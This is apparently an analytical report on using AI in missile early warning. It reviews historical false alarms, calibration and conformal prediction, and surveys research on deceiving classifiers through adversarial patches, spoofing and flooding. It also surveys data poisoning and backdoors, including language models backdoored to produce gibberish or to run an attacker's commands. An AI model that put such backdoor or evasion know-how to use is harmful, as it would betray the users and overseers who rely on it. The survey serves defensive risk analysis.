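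Thule also lacked a tracking radar, which would have followed individual objects and helped to weed out false alarms. The Air Force had postponed it to save money, and construction of the first one began that month. NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the computers predicted no impact points. Strategic Air Command did the same, according to Wainstein's *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, a 1975 study from the Institute for Defense Analyses. Time credits the engineer Brainerd Holmes with identifying the moon from a description over the telephone. Engineers then changed the system to filter out the moon's echoes.

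How close the incident came to disaster is uncertain. Time describes a "frantic flap" with bombers poised on runways, while Wright notes that some accounts mention panic and others describe a calm check. Wright also repeats the popular claim that the system reported an attack with 99.9% certainty, a figure that does not appear in Ray's or Wainstein's account. Their versions are closer to the official records, though the military had an interest in portraying its staff as calm.

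Electrical interference from vehicles and maintenance equipment later caused more false reports at Thule. After engineers fixed those, satellites and their fragments began to trigger alarms at both Thule and the second site in Alaska, until a modification in July 1961 stopped them. Unlike the moon, which the designers had overlooked, satellites were a real change in conditions, since the first one had reached orbit only a month before the Air Force wrote its requirement.

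### Sunlight over Montana, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch, then four more. Soviet forces had brought the system into their command network only that year. Its satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, near the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. At that angle, sunlight reflected toward the sensor would normally have to pass through a long stretch of absorbing air.

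That night the satellite, the missile field around Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun were in line. Forden and colleagues think that high clouds, above much of the air that would have absorbed the sunlight, reflected it directly into the sensor, and that additional "launches" appeared as different clouds caught the light. They call this explanation a guess, but it fits the geometry and the later changes to the system. The alignment could occur only near an equinox, so a long test at another time of year might not have revealed the problem. American forces tested the DEW Line, a chain of Arctic radars for detecting bombers, from 1 May to 2 September 1958, for example, a period that includes no equinox. Such a trial can identify common causes of false alarms. Wainstein reports that one type of radar gave about 9,750 alarms, of which only 14% were genuine. Testers blamed the false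 ones on clouds, ice and electronic interference.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker that checked Soviet satellite warnings, had no second satellite with a different view of the same missile fields. He decided that the United States would not start a war with only five missiles. According to Johnson's Russia List's *Nuclear Near Miss*, he also noted that ground radars showed no attack. This was weak evidence at first, because the radars could not detect missiles until they rose above the horizon, perhaps fifteen minutes after the satellites could.

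Petrov based his argument about the number of missiles on his understanding of American strategy, not on the sensor data. His conclusion was right, but the same argument would have led him to dismiss a real attack with five missiles. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite over the eastern Atlantic to view the missile fields from another angle, and engineers later modified the hardware and software to filter out reflections like those that caused the false alarm.

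### The Norwegian research rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a rocket rising from an island off the Norwegian coast. It was a Black Brant XII, which NASA and Norwegian scientists had launched to study the northern lights. Researchers often launched rockets from the island, but this one had an unusual four-stage design. Forden and colleagues reconstructed what the radars could have detected:

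1. The first two stages fell away too low for the radars to observe.
2. The third stage burned out below the radar horizon and coasted into view behind the rest of the rocket, much as the discarded first stage of an American Trident missile would.
3. The fourth stage climbed at a speed and height similar to a Trident's second stage.
4. The rocket ejected its nosecone at about the same height and speed as a Trident.

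The rocket was heading away from Russia, but its path crossed the route that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. An analyst expecting an attack could have mistaken it for a single missile sent ahead to blind the radars. Forden and colleagues think the radar computers were almost certainly programmed to raise an alarm when they detected this pattern.

The radars lacked the resolution to tell the two rockets apart. Russia's leaders also had no reliable way to rule out an attack by Tridents from the Atlantic or Pacific. Their satellites watching the American land-based missile fields probably reassured them that no large launch had taken place. President Boris Yeltsin took part in assessing the alarm, and Russian leaders reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert. Russia has never released the details, so this account of their reasoning is an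 inference from the satellites' positions.

These cases matter for AI because a trained model would have depended on the same sensors and many of the same assumptions. Designers who never thought of the moon would probably not have put it in a simulator. A trained model might also be harder to repair. Engineers at Thule could add a filter for the moon, but retraining a model to recognise one new source of error may change how it classifies other inputs, so developers have to test it again.

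### Can a model flag inputs that it was not trained for?

One answer to these failures is for the software to recognise unfamiliar inputs and refer them to a person, so that it does not have to classify every input correctly. The software typically measures how far a new track lies from the training examples and flags the track if the distance exceeds a cut-off. This works only if unfamiliar events look unusual in the features the software measures.

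A detector for unfamiliar inputs would have had mixed results on the three incidents. The moon took about twenty minutes to pass from one radar fan to the other, while planners expected a missile's entire flight to last between 33 and 46 minutes, so a detector that measured crossing time would probably have flagged it. The reflections in 1983 might have matched a missile in brightness but not in movement. American satellites of the period used movement to remove clutter, because a missile normally moves to a new part of the image within ten seconds and most natural signals hardly move. The research rocket is the hardest case because its radar track resembled a Trident's so closely that a detector trained on Trident tracks might not have flagged it, even though the rocket was not a missile.

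The base-rate problem also applies to these flags. If a detector flagged 1% of the familiar tracks among the Space Force's 6,500 a month, crews would receive about 65 false flags a month and perhaps one for an unfamiliar event. Developers can raise the cut-off to reduce the false flags, but they cannot measure how many unfamiliar events the detector would then miss, because they can test it only with events that somebody has thought of.

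Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs could not distinguish a real nuclear attack from a new kind of sensor fault. Both are absent from the real training data, so the detector would flag both. The flag would show only that the model's classification is unreliable. It would still be useful in a filter like the Space Force's, because it could keep unfamiliar tracks on the crew's screens instead of letting the software discard them.

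### What a confidence score means

In its solicitation, the DIU asks for a confidence score with each alert. A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that about 90% of the tracks with a score of 90% turn out to be real. Developers usually calibrate a model by comparing its scores with the true answers on examples kept out of training, then adjusting the scores to match. This assumes that the tracks in use contain the same mix of missiles and clutter as those examples. In the wartime example above, the model's 5% score should have been 34%, even though the missiles and the clutter looked the same as before.

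A model's confidence score may be even less informative when the input is unfamiliar. Horowitz and colleagues cite research in which image classifiers made high-confidence predictions for unrecognisable images. The researchers created these images deliberately, so the result does not measure how often such errors happen by accident, but it shows that a high score does not guarantee that an input resembles the training data. Nobody can check against real cases whether a model's scores for nuclear attack are well calibrated.

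Conformal prediction is a more rigorous method. Instead of one answer, it gives a set of possible answers, with a guarantee of how often the set will contain the true one. For a 99% guarantee, the basic procedure is:

1. Set aside n labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. For each example, calculate an error score, such as one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct category.
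3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position 0.99 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off.
4. For a new track, include every category whose error score is no higher than the cut-off.

The set might contain only "missile" in a clear case but "missile or clutter" in a doubtful one, which shows the crew that the model has not ruled out either. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, although such a model will give many doubtful answers. Its one assumption is exchangeability, which means that the new track is as likely as any of the set-aside examples to have the highest error score, the second highest, and so on. An attack unlike anything in those examples breaks this assumption.

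The guarantee can also mislead in ordinary traffic, because it applies to all tracks together. In 6,500 tracks a month, a 99% guarantee allows an average of 65 mistakes, but only about five of the tracks are real events. The software could label all five as clutter and still meet the guarantee.

Developers can avoid this by calibrating separately on real events. But with n examples of a category, the highest guarantee the method can give without always including that category is n / (n + 1). If the Space Force's study contained roughly 83 real events, as its monthly traffic would suggest, the limit would be 98.8%. A guarantee of 99.9% would take at least 999 real events. For nuclear attacks n is zero, so the limit is also zero. Developers could use simulated attacks instead, but the guarantee would then apply only to attacks like those in the simulator.

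More advanced versions relax the assumption of exchangeability. Some give more weight to examples that resemble current conditions, which requires knowing how much the frequency of each kind of input has changed. Others adjust the cut-off as mistakes come to light, which suits gradual changes with regular feedback, such as the growing number of satellites after 1960. In a nuclear attack, adjusting the cut-off after the first mistake might be too late.

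### When the software declines to answer

The software can abstain, withholding a classification and referring the track to a person, when a detector flags the input as unfamiliar, the confidence score is low, or the prediction set contains more than one class. Abstention reduces errors if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. It does not prevent confident errors, such as classifying a cloud as a missile because it looks exactly like the missiles in a flawed training simulator.

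When software abstains, the crew needs time to decide for itself. Tamburrini points out that the time people need to verify an AI system's answer may cancel out the time automation was supposed to save. If software abstained on 2% of ordinary tracks, a crew would have about 130 extra decisions a month, or four a day. In an attack with several hundred missiles, it might abstain on most of them in the few minutes before the crew must make its first report.

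Designers would need a default for tracks that nobody can review in time. If the system treats them as real, an unfamiliar burst of clutter could cause a false alarm. If it discards them, it could miss an unfamiliar attack.

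## Can an adversary deceive the sensors or the classifier?

An adversary who knew what the system does with unreviewed tracks could use a burst of ambiguous signals to cause a false alarm or to conceal an attack. The false alarms of 1960, 1983 and 1995 were accidents. Someone who wants the system to fail does not have to wait for such an accident and can look for the inputs that it handles worst. Error rates in ordinary traffic are therefore a poor guide to performance against deliberate deception, which takes three main forms:

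- Spoofing means producing false signals that a sensor records as real. The sensor is working properly, and the classifier may be too. A decoy that gives off the same infrared light as a missile plume is an example.
- An adversarial example is an input altered deliberately so that a model misclassifies it. The object is real, and a person looking at the same data might identify it correctly, but the alteration exploits a flaw in the rule that the model learned.
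- Flooding means creating so many false or ambiguous signals that the crew and its software cannot assess them all in time. No single signal has to be convincing.

(An adversary with access to the system could instead corrupt its training data or change what a sensor has recorded, which is a separate problem.)

A better classifier can resist adversarial examples, but it cannot detect a perfect spoof, because it would have to give two different labels to identical measurements. The Norwegian research rocket closely resembled a missile even though nobody intended it to. The most convincing way to imitate a missile launch is to launch another missile, which no classifier should dismiss.

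Flooding is a problem mainly because it leaves operators too little time to review each track. With the Space Force's filter, they would face about 43 tracks a day. Suppose an adversary created 300 ambiguous ones in three minutes, roughly the time a crew has before its first report. At ten seconds a track, one operator could review 18 of them. A classifier could sort all 300, so AI could help. But software designed to be cautious would refer ambiguous signals back to the crew. In its solicitation, the DIU asks for software that can handle sudden bursts of data, and software could meet that requirement while misclassifying the data.

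### How a small change can alter a classification

Let x be an input, such as the list of brightness values in an image, and let C(x) be the category that the model assigns to it. If C(x) is correct, the altered input x + δ is an adversarial example when:

C(x + δ) ≠ C(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the change, ‖δ‖ is its size and ε is the largest size allowed. Size is often measured as the largest change to any single pixel. In that case, if ε is 1% of the brightness range, every pixel may change by up to that amount.

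*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an untargeted attack, which causes any wrong answer, from a targeted attack, which causes a particular one. Targeted attacks are usually harder, but the two are the same for a filter that labels tracks real or false, because only one wrong answer is possible for each track.

Small changes can have a large effect because the attacker can make them all push in the same direction. Suppose a model adds up n measurements, each of which normally varies by about σ, independently of the others. These variations partly cancel, so the total normally varies by about σ√n. An attacker who moves every measurement by ε in the most harmful direction shifts the total by nε, which is √n × ε/σ times its normal variation. If each measurement is changed by a tenth of its normal variation, the total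 shifts by ten times its normal variation for an image of 10,000 pixels, but by only 0.6 times for a set of 36 measurements.

Trained classifiers are more complicated than this, but the calculation suggests why images are so vulnerable. A model that uses a few dozen features of a track may be less sensitive to tiny changes, but an adversary can make larger ones. Researchers often keep changes too small for a person to notice, but a missile crew sees a processed track and has no unaltered version to compare it with. The attacker is therefore limited by what a missile or decoy can physically do.

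### From pixels to physical objects

In *Deep adversarial attack on target detection systems*, Osahor and Nasrabadi (2021) made small changes to infrared images so that a detector missed targets that an expert could still recognise. They edited the images directly, but an adversary outside a warning system controls only the scene in front of the sensor, which makes the attack harder.

The first difficulty is producing the pattern. *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs* (2021) notes that printing alone cannot produce an infrared adversarial image, because a thermal camera records heat radiation, not ink. The researchers instead mounted small bulbs on cardboard. Others change a surface's emissivity, which is how strongly it radiates at a given temperature.

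The pattern must also work from different distances and angles, in different weather, and through the sensor's blur and noise. Attackers usually simulate many such conditions and choose the pattern that fools the model best on average, a method called expectation over transformation. Like a model trained on simulated data, the pattern may fail in conditions that the simulator leaves out or gets wrong.

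In *Adversarial Infrared Geometry*, Tiliwalidi, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured how much less effective attacks on an infrared detector were in physical tests than in digital ones. They hid cold patches in simple shapes inside pedestrians' clothing. Lines deceived the detector 93.1% of the time in digital tests but 61.1% in physical ones. The success rate fell from 86.8% to 61.2% for triangles, but only from 100% to 96.2% for ellipses. Larger changes generally lose less of their effect in the physical world but are easier for people to notice. This could favour an attacker in missile warning, because nobody is close enough to notice the changes.

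### Hiding cars with aluminium stickers

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*, tried to hide real cars from an object detector, which is software that finds and labels the objects in an image. They worked in four steps:

1. They photographed a Mercedes with a thermal camera and built a three-dimensional infrared model of it.
2. They used the detector's internal calculations to find shapes that lowered its confidence that a car was present.
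3. They cut the shapes from aluminium film 0.08 millimetres thick. At the same temperature, aluminium gives off about an eighth as much infrared radiation as a car's surface, so the stickers appear dark to the camera.
4. They put the designed stickers, randomly shaped stickers or no stickers on two cars and filmed them in car parks from various angles and distances.

The researchers took 3,688 images from 30 videos. When the cars' engines were running, the detector missed 91.49% of the cars with the designed stickers, 6.21% of those with random stickers and 0.66% of those with none. The random stickers were a control, and their much smaller effect shows that the particular shapes mattered, not just the presence of cold-looking metal. Each sticker cost about 20 US cents.

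The result is strong for this detector and these two cars, but the thousands of images came from the same few videos, so they are not independent trials. The researchers also had full access to the detector. They tested the pattern on six other detectors only in simulation, where it succeeded between 73% and 96% of the time. Some of those detectors were unreliable even without the pattern. One missed a quarter of the unmodified cars and half of the cars with random stickers.

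### Projecting patterns onto traffic signs

Zimmer and colleagues shone a near-infrared torch through a printed film to project patterns onto traffic signs. People cannot see this light, but a camera without an infrared filter can record it. The equipment cost less than $50. The researchers submitted altered images to the model, observed the probabilities it returned and kept the changes that moved it towards the wrong answer, without using its internal workings.

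The researchers tested ten patterns for each of five goals, which included making a stop sign register as a speed limit and hiding a sign completely. All the patterns worked indoors, and between eight and ten for each goal worked in an outdoor car park. When the researchers drove past the signs at up to 30 kilometres an hour, the attacks succeeded in about 80% to 99% of the video frames, depending on the goal and speed.

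They also proposed a way to detect the attack. The projected patterns add many edges, so the method counts the separate shapes in an image and flags the image if there are too many. In tests with a stationary camera, it missed about 2% of the attack images and flagged no genuine signs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of flags that are correct, was 99%. In a moving car, it missed about a quarter of the attack images and flagged about 3% of genuine signs, and its F1 score fell to 85%. The researchers chose the cut-offs using images from these same experiments, so the method may perform worse on new images.

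The F1 score also depends on how common attacks are. In the stationary tests, 400 of the 454 images were attacks, whereas almost none would be in missile warning. If a detector wrongly flagged 3.4% of the Space Force's 6,500 monthly tracks, the rate at which this one wrongly flagged genuine signs in the moving car, crews would receive about 220 false flags a month. An attacker who knew the rule could also look for patterns with fewer shapes.

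A filter that blocks near-infrared light could stop the attack without having to recognise it, though Zimmer and colleagues note that such filters make cameras worse in low light. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) also proposes filters against its own attack, a spinning display of near-infrared lights tested on 12 models at distances of up to 20 metres. The display works only in low light, because the camera's exposure has to last for a whole rotation.

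### A patch that can change its pattern

Fixed patterns may not suit every background. *AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch of 24 cells whose emissivity changes when a voltage is applied. Most of the team works at China's National University of Defense Technology. They present the patch as a way to help military equipment survive on the battlefield, but they tested it on people.

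The researchers made one pattern for fields and another for urban surroundings. The field pattern hid people from the detector 82.35% of the time in a field but only 41.67% of the time in a city. The urban pattern did better in the city, hiding people 56.25% of the time.

The switchable device did no better in a field, and only slightly better in a city, than a general-purpose patch of foil and insulating tape that could not change its pattern. The foil patch, which had a finer grid, succeeded 82.42% of the time in the field and 52.78% in the city. Chen and colleagues claim up to 91.55% for switchable patches in their abstract, but that figure matches none of the results in their tables. Success also depended heavily on the detector. In digital tests, the attack succeeded 81.18% of the time against the detector it was designed for and 23.95% against a newer version from the same family.

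Success rates from different infrared studies are hard to compare because researchers evaluate attacks inconsistently. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) makes this criticism and proposes a standard set of measures. The studies do show that cheap physical objects can deceive particular infrared detectors at short range.

### Satellite and radar images

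Attacks on satellite image classifiers are closer to missile warning in one respect, because the sensor is in orbit. *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector* (2021) describes a specially coloured cube that would make a satellite's software label a clear scene as cloudy. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew everything about the model, and they acknowledge that their real-world testing was limited. If a system discarded cloudy images, the attacker could make it discard a clear one without hiding anything in the scene. An attacker could similarly try to make a filter that discards false missile tracks discard a real one.

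A satellite may also observe the same place many times, which should help the defender if an attack sometimes fails. Suppose that a satellite measures a missile every ten seconds during a four-minute burn, and that an attack deceives the classifier in 90% of the measurements, independently each time. The attack would deceive the classifier in all 24 measurements only about 8% of the time. *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (Czaja, Fendley et al., 2018) studied attacks on a classifier that could use several images of one location, but only in digital experiments.

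However, real errors may not be independent. In one of Zimmer and colleagues' driving tests, the model misread the sign the same way in all but one of 163 frames. A pattern that exploits a lasting flaw in the model can succeed repeatedly, so 24 measurements may provide little more protection than one.

Researchers have also created adversarial examples for classifiers of synthetic aperture radar images, which are pictures of the ground made with a moving antenna. In much of this work, they alter the finished image. A physical attacker would have to change how an object reflects radio waves, and the reflections vary with the viewing angle. Early-warning radars mainly measure the distance, direction and speed of objects in flight, so results from images of ground vehicles are only indirect evidence about these radars.

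### What carries over to missile warning

None of these experiments attacked a missile-warning classifier, and no public test of that kind appears to exist. If armed forces have carried out such tests, the results are probably classified. Any judgement about missile warning therefore depends on how similar it is to the tasks in these experiments, and they differ in several important ways.

Resolution is the most obvious difference between these attacks and an attack on a missile-warning satellite. The car stickers and the switchable patch work because the camera can resolve their shapes. A satellite may record a rocket plume as only a few pixels, too few to resolve a pattern on the missile's surface. The plume is also far brighter than the missile's body. The wavelengths differ too. The switchable patch works at 8 to 14 micrometres and the projected patterns at about 0.8, while hot exhaust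 is especially bright near 2.7 and 4.3 micrometres.

The Space Force's filter also relies on features such as motion, speed and altitude, which are difficult to disguise. A missile must reach about seven kilometres a second to fly between continents, and an attacker cannot slow it down to resemble clutter without shortening its range. Imitating a missile is also difficult, because a stationary heat source might match a plume's brightness but would not move like one. An attacker has some freedom, since missiles can vary in brightness and follow different paths, but much less than when choosing the colours of a sticker.

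An adversary would also have less access to the model. Zimmer and colleagues allowed up to 2,500 queries for each physical pattern, but an adversary cannot submit thousands of test tracks to an American warning system and read the scores. The usual alternative is to develop the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the real one. In the study's digital tests, attacks transferred between different types of model 56% to 77% of the time, but all the models were trained on the same public collection of signs. An adversary without the Space Force's logs would have a poorer substitute and could not be sure that the attack would work before using it.

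The mathematical weakness carries over to early-warning classifiers, because any trained classifier has a boundary between its categories, and a small change can move some inputs near that boundary to the wrong side. Replacing the classifier with rules would not remove the problem, since rules also have thresholds that an adversary can try to stay below. Rules are easier to inspect, though, and engineers can work out which inputs would pass them.

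These differences suggest that the published success rates of 80% or 90% do not apply to a satellite watching for missiles. The rates are more relevant to other parts of the system the DIU wants, which would combine infrared tracks with video and satellite imagery. For instance, a detector that looks for mobile launchers in images does a task much like finding cars. If an adversary fooled that detector, the error could affect how officers interpreted a later missile warning.

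### Who would gain from deceiving a warning system?

An adversary might want to create a false attack signal, hide a real attack or make the other side stop trusting its warnings. Research on these motives is limited. In *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, a study for the US State Department based on workshops and a tabletop exercise, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) observe that earlier work mostly describes weaknesses in NC3 and seldom examines when a state would attack them.

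If an attacker could hide its launch, the other side might lose its land-based missiles before it could fire them. This would be difficult because the attacker would have to hide hundreds of missiles, or at least enough to prevent a timely response. But if the missiles were identical, the same flaw in a classifier might hide all of them, so their chances of being hidden would not be independent. Hiding only some of them could also help the attacker. A crew that saw five tracks from an attack of several hundred missiles might dismiss them as too few for a real attack, as Petrov did with a false alarm in 1983.

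An attacker would still have to defeat the radars, and the submarines could retaliate even if nobody noticed the attack until the warheads landed. Few governments would risk a nuclear war on an untested method of deceiving software. A state that fears an undetected attack may nevertheless adopt AI to prevent one. Wehsener and colleagues write that the Chinese military has worried about such an attack, particularly since China's split with the Soviet Union, and that this makes it especially likely to use AI in early warning. If the AI discards tracks, it could give an attacker a new way to hide an attack.

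An adversary may find it easier to undermine trust in the data than to deceive the sensors or the classifier. Wehsener and colleagues' participants discussed a "liar's dividend", in which an attacker who has corrupted some data benefits because leaders doubt all of it and cannot decide. In the tabletop exercise, players were already more confident in human sources than in machine ones.

An adversary can make alarms less credible without spoofing the system, by convincing the other side that spoofing is possible. In the earlier crisis example, the chance of attack that day was one in a thousand, and an alarm had a 78% chance of being real. If leaders believe there is also a one in a thousand chance that an adversary will successfully spoof the system that day, then by Bayes' rule they should put the chance that an alarm is real at about 44%. More doubt makes a mistaken launch less likely but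 could also cause leaders to dismiss a real attack.

### Would any state want its rival to believe it was under attack?

A state that faked a nuclear attack would risk provoking the victim to respond with real missiles. Even a 1% chance of a nuclear launch would outweigh almost anything the state could gain from a false alarm. This is a strong reason to doubt that Russia, China or the United States would simulate a mass attack on one of the others. It does not apply to hiding a real attack or undermining trust in the warning system, since neither requires the victim to believe that missiles are coming.

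The objection also assumes that the deceiving state can predict the response. That state might want only a limited reaction, such as a costly alert that reveals how the other side's forces behave. In June 1980, false data led bomber crews to start their engines and an airborne command post to take off, and an observer could have learned from both. A government that believed it could cause this much alarm and no more would be relying on guesses about secret procedures and, if the other side used AI, about a model it had never been able to test.

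Deception might also reach nuclear officers unintentionally. Decoys, jamming and false signals are ordinary tools of conventional war, and a state might use them to protect its aircraft or exhaust an enemy's missile defences. Since most American NC3 systems also serve conventional operations, signals meant to confuse a missile-defence crew could appear in nuclear early warning too. This seems the most plausible route to a false attack signal, because each side could be acting rationally for conventional reasons. The danger could be greater if the victim discovered the deception. According to Wehsener and colleagues, any attack on Russia's NC3 is a possible justification for nuclear use under Russian doctrine, and Russian leaders might not regard interference with a warning sensor as ordinary conventional deception.

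A third party has different incentives because it would expect any retaliation to fall on someone else. A state or armed group might hope to draw two nuclear powers into a conflict, which strategists call catalytic war, or to make them mobilise against each other. In the 1995 incident, Russian officers had to consider whether a Norwegian rocket was an American missile, which shows that such a mistake is possible in principle.

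Third-party provocation would still be hard to carry out. The signal would have to come from a place where the supposed attacker might launch, at a time when an attack seemed plausible, and other sensors would have to not contradict it. A government close enough to either nuclear power to attempt this would probably also suffer from the war. An extremist group might care less about the consequences but would have fewer means to produce a convincing launch. The provocation might also be exposed, because the two powers could compare what they had detected if they had time and were willing to believe each other.

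## Can the model or its data be corrupted before a crisis?

An adversary could tamper with the data and software that go into a warning system years before attempting any spoofing or flooding, which take place while the system is running. Data poisoning means corrupting a model by tampering with its training data. Crude poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy, which ordinary tests would probably reveal. A backdoor is harder to notice because it is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

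*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) describes an early example in which a pair of reading glasses was the trigger for a face-recognition system. The system identified anyone wearing them as a person the attacker had chosen, while a different pair had no effect. To plant such a backdoor, an attacker typically adds the trigger to some training examples and mislabels them. The model learns the ordinary rule from the clean examples and the exception from the poisoned ones, so it can still score well on any test that lacks the trigger.

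### Where an attacker could intervene

1. Data collection. An attacker could add false recordings or delete real ones. An attacker with no access to the files could still create events for the sensors to record.
2. Labelling. Someone has to mark each past track as real or false, and an attacker who could change those labels might mark certain missiles as clutter. A few changes could matter because real events are so rare. If the Space Force's study contained roughly 83 of them, nine altered labels would affect more than a tenth.
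3. Pretrained components. Developers often adapt a model that another organisation trained on general data. It may already contain a backdoor.
4. Training. Whoever runs the training controls the code, the random numbers it uses and the finished model.
5. Updates. A malicious update could replace a sound model. The automated retraining that the DIU favours would also give an attacker repeated chances to poison the data.
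6. Live data links. An attacker could leave the model alone and change the measurements on their way in, or the results on their way out.

An outsider has few of these opportunities to corrupt the Space Force's filter, because the team developed it from logs of past operations. An outsider would have more with the DIU's system, because commercial vendors would build it and it would draw on many more sources of data.

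### Poisoned sensor classifiers

In *Physical Backdoor*, the closest public experiment to infrared warning, Yin, Lou and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor in a detector that finds cars in thermal images. They added warm patches to cars in some of the training images, then deleted the "car" label or changed it to "person". For the physical test, they attached an electric heater to a signboard, for less than $5, and controlled its temperature remotely. At a road junction and in a car park, the attacks succeeded more than 96% of the time on average. In one version the heater affected only the car that carried it, while in another it affected every car within a range that the attacker could adjust by changing the temperature.

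Yin and colleagues edited the training images directly. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026) simulates an attacker who poisons signals before anyone records them. The targeted classifier identifies how a radio signal encodes information. The attacker alters some signals so that the transmitter's amplifier distorts them, and the distortion becomes the trigger. With 5% of the signals poisoned, the attack succeeded about 95% of the time. But the attacker also changed the labels, which would require access to the dataset.

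An adversary could influence the data used to train a missile warning model because satellites record whatever other countries launch or burn. Without access to the labels, it might create unusual but harmless events, which crews would correctly label as false alarms, and hope that the model learned to dismiss anything with the same unusual feature. This attack is hypothetical and would be difficult, because the adversary would not know which recordings or features the developers used and would later have to reproduce the unusual feature on a real missile.

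Simple models are vulnerable too, which matters because the Space Force's filter uses dozens of features of each track, a task that may not need a large neural network. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports backdoors that worked 97% to 100% of the time in classifiers such as logistic regression and random forests. On images of handwritten digits without the trigger, accuracy changed by at most slightly more than one percentage point.

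### How many poisoned examples does it take?

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger datasets harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on language models. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and larger models received more clean text, as is normal. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each containing ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

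Adding 250 poisoned documents to the training data taught models of every size tested to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with only 100 documents. The 250 documents made up just 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, which included more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest model's.

The experiment has important limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that does little harm, and 13 billion parameters is small compared with leading models. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a language model into a usable product. They did plant a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, and it slowly weakened as they continued training the model on clean text.

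Later work shows that more harmful backdoors can also survive further training, though they may need much more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made a model run an attacker's commands on the user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text, or about 500,000 documents, then trained the models further on clean data. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, obeyed the trigger at least once in 32 attempts on about 93% of test prompts. The trigger was an ordinary kind of file path that could appear without any action by the attacker. A rare string of characters used as the trigger worked on only 10.5% of prompts, and on 1.4% with 2,500 poisoned documents. Ability tests on clean inputs did not reveal the backdoor.

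Researchers also disagree about whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters. *SilentCall* (2026), which studied the later adaptation of a model, found evidence that the number matters. Its backdoors became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples, and none took hold below 750, even when poisoned examples made up almost half the data. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that the share mattered for another kind of attack, in which 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000 (40% in both cases).

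None of these figures shows how many poisoned tracks a missile-warning classifier would tolerate. In a log of 100,000 tracks, 250 poisoned tracks would be 0.25%, while the 5% in Salmi and Bogucka's simulation would be 5,000. The results do show that developers cannot rely on a large amount of clean data to dilute the poison.

### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, considered a customer who pays an outside company to train a classifier with two possible answers. A dishonest company delivers a classifier h and keeps a secret key. For any input x, the key lets the company find a slightly different input x′ such that:

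h(x′) ≠ h(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored classifier h from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such backdoors are possible in two settings.

The first uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a component that treats part of each input as a signature for the rest and reverses the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. Ordinary inputs have practically no chance of containing a valid signature, and a tester cannot forge one, so no feasible amount of testing would find an input on which the altered and original classifiers differ. This works for any model, but the guarantee covers only testers who submit inputs and observe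 answers, not those who can inspect the model.

In the second setting, the customer can inspect the whole model and its training data without finding the backdoor. The proof covers two fairly simple types of model whose training begins by drawing random numbers. The company follows the correct training procedure on the correct data, but chooses numbers with a hidden pattern. To notice the pattern, the customer would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve.

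The theorem does not show that any model in use has a backdoor, or that every type of model could hide one from an inspector. It concerns a dishonest trainer, not an outsider who slips false examples into the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces. The theorem also does not rule out disabling a backdoor without finding it. For instance, adding random noise to each input can disrupt a trigger, although a dishonest trainer who knew about the noise could design the trigger to withstand it.

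A signature would also be harder to use against missile warning, because it works only if every digit is exact, and a missile's measurements reach the classifier through a changing atmosphere and a noisy sensor. An attacker would therefore probably need access to the data link as well as the model.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more hopeful result for attacks that work only through the labels of the training data. If a model can learn to recognise the trigger from a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with the same number can repeat the training and get a model that recognises it too. An attacker therefore can't plant a trigger that is too complicated for such a defender to learn. But the defender needs examples of inputs with the trigger, and in missile warning the first ones might arrive during the attack.

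Some methods search a model for backdoors without such examples. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) tested one on ten clean and ten poisoned networks. The method flagged 94% of the poisoned networks but also half of the clean ones, possibly because these had learned accidental triggers. At those rates, if one model in 100 had a planted backdoor, only about 2% of the flagged models would have one. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) found no dedicated defence against backdoors in lidar and other three-dimensional sensing.

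### A trigger that appears only in an attack

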